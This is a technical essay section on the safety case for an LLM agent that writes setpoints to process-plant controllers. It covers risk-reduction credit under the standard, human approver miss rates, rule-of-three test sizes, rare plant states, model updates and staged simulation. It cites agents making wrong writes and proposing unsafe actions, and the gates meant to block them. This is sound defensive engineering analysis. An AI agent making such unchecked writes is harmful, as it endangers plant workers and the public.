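Even if a gate caught 999 of 1,000 wrong writes in testing, a plant could claim a risk reduction of only 10 for it, because the gate is part of the basic control system. The 2003 edition of the standard limited such equipment to just under 10, and the 2016 edition allows exactly 10, as Marszal of Kenexis reads out in the podcast. The miss rate of 1 in 10 in the worked example is therefore already the lowest a plant may use for ordinary control equipment.

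The 2016 edition also limits how many layers in the basic control system a plant may claim for one accident scenario. The plant can claim one if a failure of that system starts the scenario, or two if something else does, such as a broken pump. In Marszal's example, a fired heater's control system runs the flow loop, displays an alarm and automatically reduces the flame. If the flow loop fails, the plant can't claim both the alarm and the flame reduction.

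The standard doesn't specify where an agent belongs. An agent that writes setpoints does the work of a supervisory control program, so the cautious reading is that it is part of the basic control system. The only available credit then goes to the gate, and an approver who relies on the ordinary operator screens gets none. The permitted wrong-write rate is again 0.02%.

Even an agent that achieved 0.02% would not satisfy the standard. At that rate it would make 0.01 hazardous writes a year, but engineers still have to assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. The lowest accident frequency the plant could claim is therefore

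0.09 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00009 a year

This is nine times the tolerable frequency, and further tests of the agent can't reduce it. The plant needs better protection, such as a trip with a PFD of 0.001 or a relief valve that independently stops the accident at least nine times in ten. With the better trip, the permitted wrong-write rate returns to 0.2%, or 0.1 hazardous writes a year, a rate engineers may assume under the standard.

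Many engineers consider the limit of 10⁻⁵ an hour too strict, and Marszal partly agrees. If loops really failed that often, a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous loop failures a year. He defends the limit mainly because people can usually change an ordinary control loop without a management-of-change review, so human errors are more common there than one would expect from hardware statistics. This reason applies at least as strongly to an agent whose prompt somebody can edit in a text file. At the error rate reported by Hofmann and colleagues, the agent in the example would cause hazardous writes about 32 times as often as the limit allows.

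### Figures for human reviewers

The approver's miss rate of 1 in 10 is similar to the probability of 0.1 that, according to HSE, engineers typically assume for an operator failing to take the correct action in a well-designed system. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* places an alarm function in a stricter class if its probability of failure on demand, including the operator's response, is below 0.1.

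These figures are for people responding to a safety demand, often an alarm, but an approver gets no alarm when a request is wrong. At the target rate of 0.2%, the agent makes ten wrong writes a year. If the gate stops nine, the approver sees one wrong request among almost 5,000 a year. People seem very unlikely to catch nine in ten of such requests.

In the laboratory experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people followed a computer's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time. Using that figure lowers the permitted wrong-write rate to 0.03%. Process Improvement Institute reports that some companies give no credit for a human layer, partly because human error rates are hard to estimate and to measure at a particular site.

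In medicine, where there is more experience with second checks, a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces errors in giving medication, compared with single checking (cited by the consultancy Human Reliability, 2024). One possible reason is that the second person often learns the first person's answer before checking. The review gives little support for multiplying two reviewers' miss rates to estimate how often both miss an error, though it doesn't prove that second checks are useless.

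### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes no errors in n independent test commands. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. An agent with an error rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without an error. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence.

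A plant needs about 1,500 commands without an error to support a claimed error rate of 0.2%, and about 15,000 to support 0.02%. A longer test can support the same rate even with a few errors.

| Errors in the test | Commands needed for 0.2% | Commands needed for 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 2,370 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 3,150 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 3,880 | 38,800 |

The plant should choose a row before the test starts. If engineers change the prompt after each failure and try again, a bad agent will eventually pass by luck. If 20 prompts each have a true error rate of 0.2%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get through 1,500 commands without an error.

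An agent that meets the required error rate can still fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.1%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 commands without an error. At 0.02%, the chance is 74%. A company that needs to show a rate below 0.2% should therefore look for an agent several times better than that, or plan a longer test that tolerates some errors.

The test commands also have to be independent. Running 50 commands 30 times each gives 1,500 results, but repeats of the same command aren't independent, because the model may misread an ambiguous command every time and a clear one never. The test needs new wording, starting values and plant conditions.

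A more basic objection to using these numbers is that a model's errors come from its training and its instructions. This makes them systematic failures, and IEC notes that engineers can assess many of those only qualitatively. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly warns that traditional software testing fails to capture the behaviour of systems built on language models. It is still reasonable to ask how often a request triggers an error, because requests vary unpredictably even if the model's weakness is fixed, but the answer applies only to the mix of requests in the test.

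### What 50 commands and 43 crafted proposals can support

GPT-5 mini made no wrong writes in Hofmann and colleagues' 50 commands. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its wrong-write rate is about 6%, so the test can't show that it is better than the 5.6% average for all five models. Supporting the 0.2% target would take about 1,500 commands with no wrong writes, 30 times as many as were tested.

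The average is uncertain. Even if all 250 results were independent, 14 wrong commands would be compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. The uncertainty is larger than that because every model received the same 50 commands, so the results were not fully independent.

The 5.6% figure also covers only explicit commands such as "reduce speed by 10". An agent that decides what to change has a harder task. In Schall's simulated scenarios, the model proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70% of runs. A good score on explicit commands is therefore weak evidence that an agent that chooses its own setpoints is safe.

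Schall wrote the 43 proposals to test the gate instead of the model, and gave them the kinds of faults the checks cover. Catching all 43 would support a miss rate of at most 7%, better than the 1 in 10 in the worked example, only if they had been a random sample of an agent's wrong writes. In Hofmann and colleagues' test, nine of the 14 wrong commands were sign errors. If three of those nine had produced a value inside the permitted range, a gate without a direction check would have missed 21% of the wrong commands, yet it could still catch all 43 of Schall's proposals.

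Crafted cases are better than a random sample for finding gaps in the rules, because they can include dangerous faults that occur once in ten years. A single miss shows engineers what to fix. To estimate the gate's miss rate, though, the plant needs wrong writes that the agent produced itself. The gate would have to catch all of 29 such writes to support a miss rate of at most 1 in 10. This takes longer with a more accurate agent, because its wrong writes are rarer. An agent with an error rate of 5.6% produces 29 wrong writes in about 520 commands, while one that meets the 0.2% target needs about 14,500.

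### Rare plant states

A random sample of a year's requests comes mostly from normal production. If 1% of requests are made during start-up, a test of 1,500 contains about 15 of them. Even if the agent makes no errors in those 15, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate during start-up is 18%. The Bayer explosion shows how dangerous that phase can be.

Engineers can test each plant state, such as normal production or start-up, separately. At 1,500 commands per state, four states would need 6,000 commands. It is often easier to have the gate block the agent's writes in any state without enough evidence. The safety case then covers fewer states, and operators handle the others, such as start-up, as they did before.

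Some states are too rare to appear on any list, such as a power failure during cleaning while one sensor is out of service. Testing more ordinary commands adds almost no evidence about these states, so the safety argument has to rely on the trip and on limits that hold in every state.

### New model versions

An error rate applies only to the model version, prompt and set of tools that were tested. Koelemij, who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, writes in *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (2026) that a single validation can't establish that an AI system remains valid, because model versions, data quality and operating conditions all change.

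This limits the evidence a plant can gather itself. At 5,000 requests a year, collecting 1,500 takes almost four months and collecting 15,000 takes three years. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, the plant can gather enough evidence for the 0.2% claim and then use the tested version for two more months, but the model will always be replaced before the plant has enough evidence for the 0.02% claim.

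A new version can score higher on average and still make new errors, so a supplier's claim that it is generally better isn't enough reason to keep relying on the old results. In Hofmann and colleagues' test, GPT-5 failed on a command that the smaller GPT-5 nano got right. Old test commands remain useful for finding faults that have returned, but the plant also needs new commands. If engineers adjusted the prompt until the old commands worked, success on those commands is no longer evidence that others will work.

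The evidence for limits in the controller and a separate trip remains valid when the model changes, provided the new version doesn't require them to act more often than the designers assumed.

### Simulation, hardware-in-the-loop and advisory operation

The plant doesn't generate requests fast enough, so most of the 1,500 or 15,000 commands have to run in a simulation. If each takes ten seconds, running all 15,000 takes less than two days, and engineers can repeat the whole test for every new version. Later stages replace the simulated parts with real ones.

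| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent and the gate | The error rate over thousands of commands, including start-up and sensor faults | Behaviour that the simulation gets wrong |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also the controller | Lost connections, repeated writes, wrong units or addresses | Faults of the real equipment and sensors |
| Advisory operation | Also the plant and its operators, but the agent can't write | Whether real requests resemble the test commands | How the plant responds to the agent's own writes |
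| Limited writing | Everything, for a few harmless variables | Problems that arise when the agent's changes affect its next decision | Rare accidents |

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real controller to a simulated process, the setup Zhou and colleagues used for their attacks. In such a test, engineers can disconnect the network halfway through a write, which they would be unlikely to try on a running reactor.

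In advisory operation, the agent proposes a value and the operator makes the change. As with approvals, the operator should enter a value before seeing the proposal. Somebody then has to examine each disagreement, because the operator may be the one who is wrong. This stage also carries some risk because, as Koelemij points out, bad advice can lead an operator to enter a bad setpoint even if the agent has no write access.

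Advisory operation is also a good time to test the approvers. Software can insert deliberately wrong requests and make sure none reaches the controller. If approvers catch the first 29, the result supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 10. At one inserted request a week, the test takes about seven months. People who know a wrong request arrives every week will probably read more carefully than people who see one a year, so the measured miss rate is likely to be too low.

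By the rule of three, a year of 5,000 writes in the last stage, all correct, would support a wrong-write rate of at most 0.06%. A year without an accident would show only that accidents happen at most three times a year. To demonstrate directly a rate of at most one accident in 100,000 years, the plant would have to run for 300,000 years without one.
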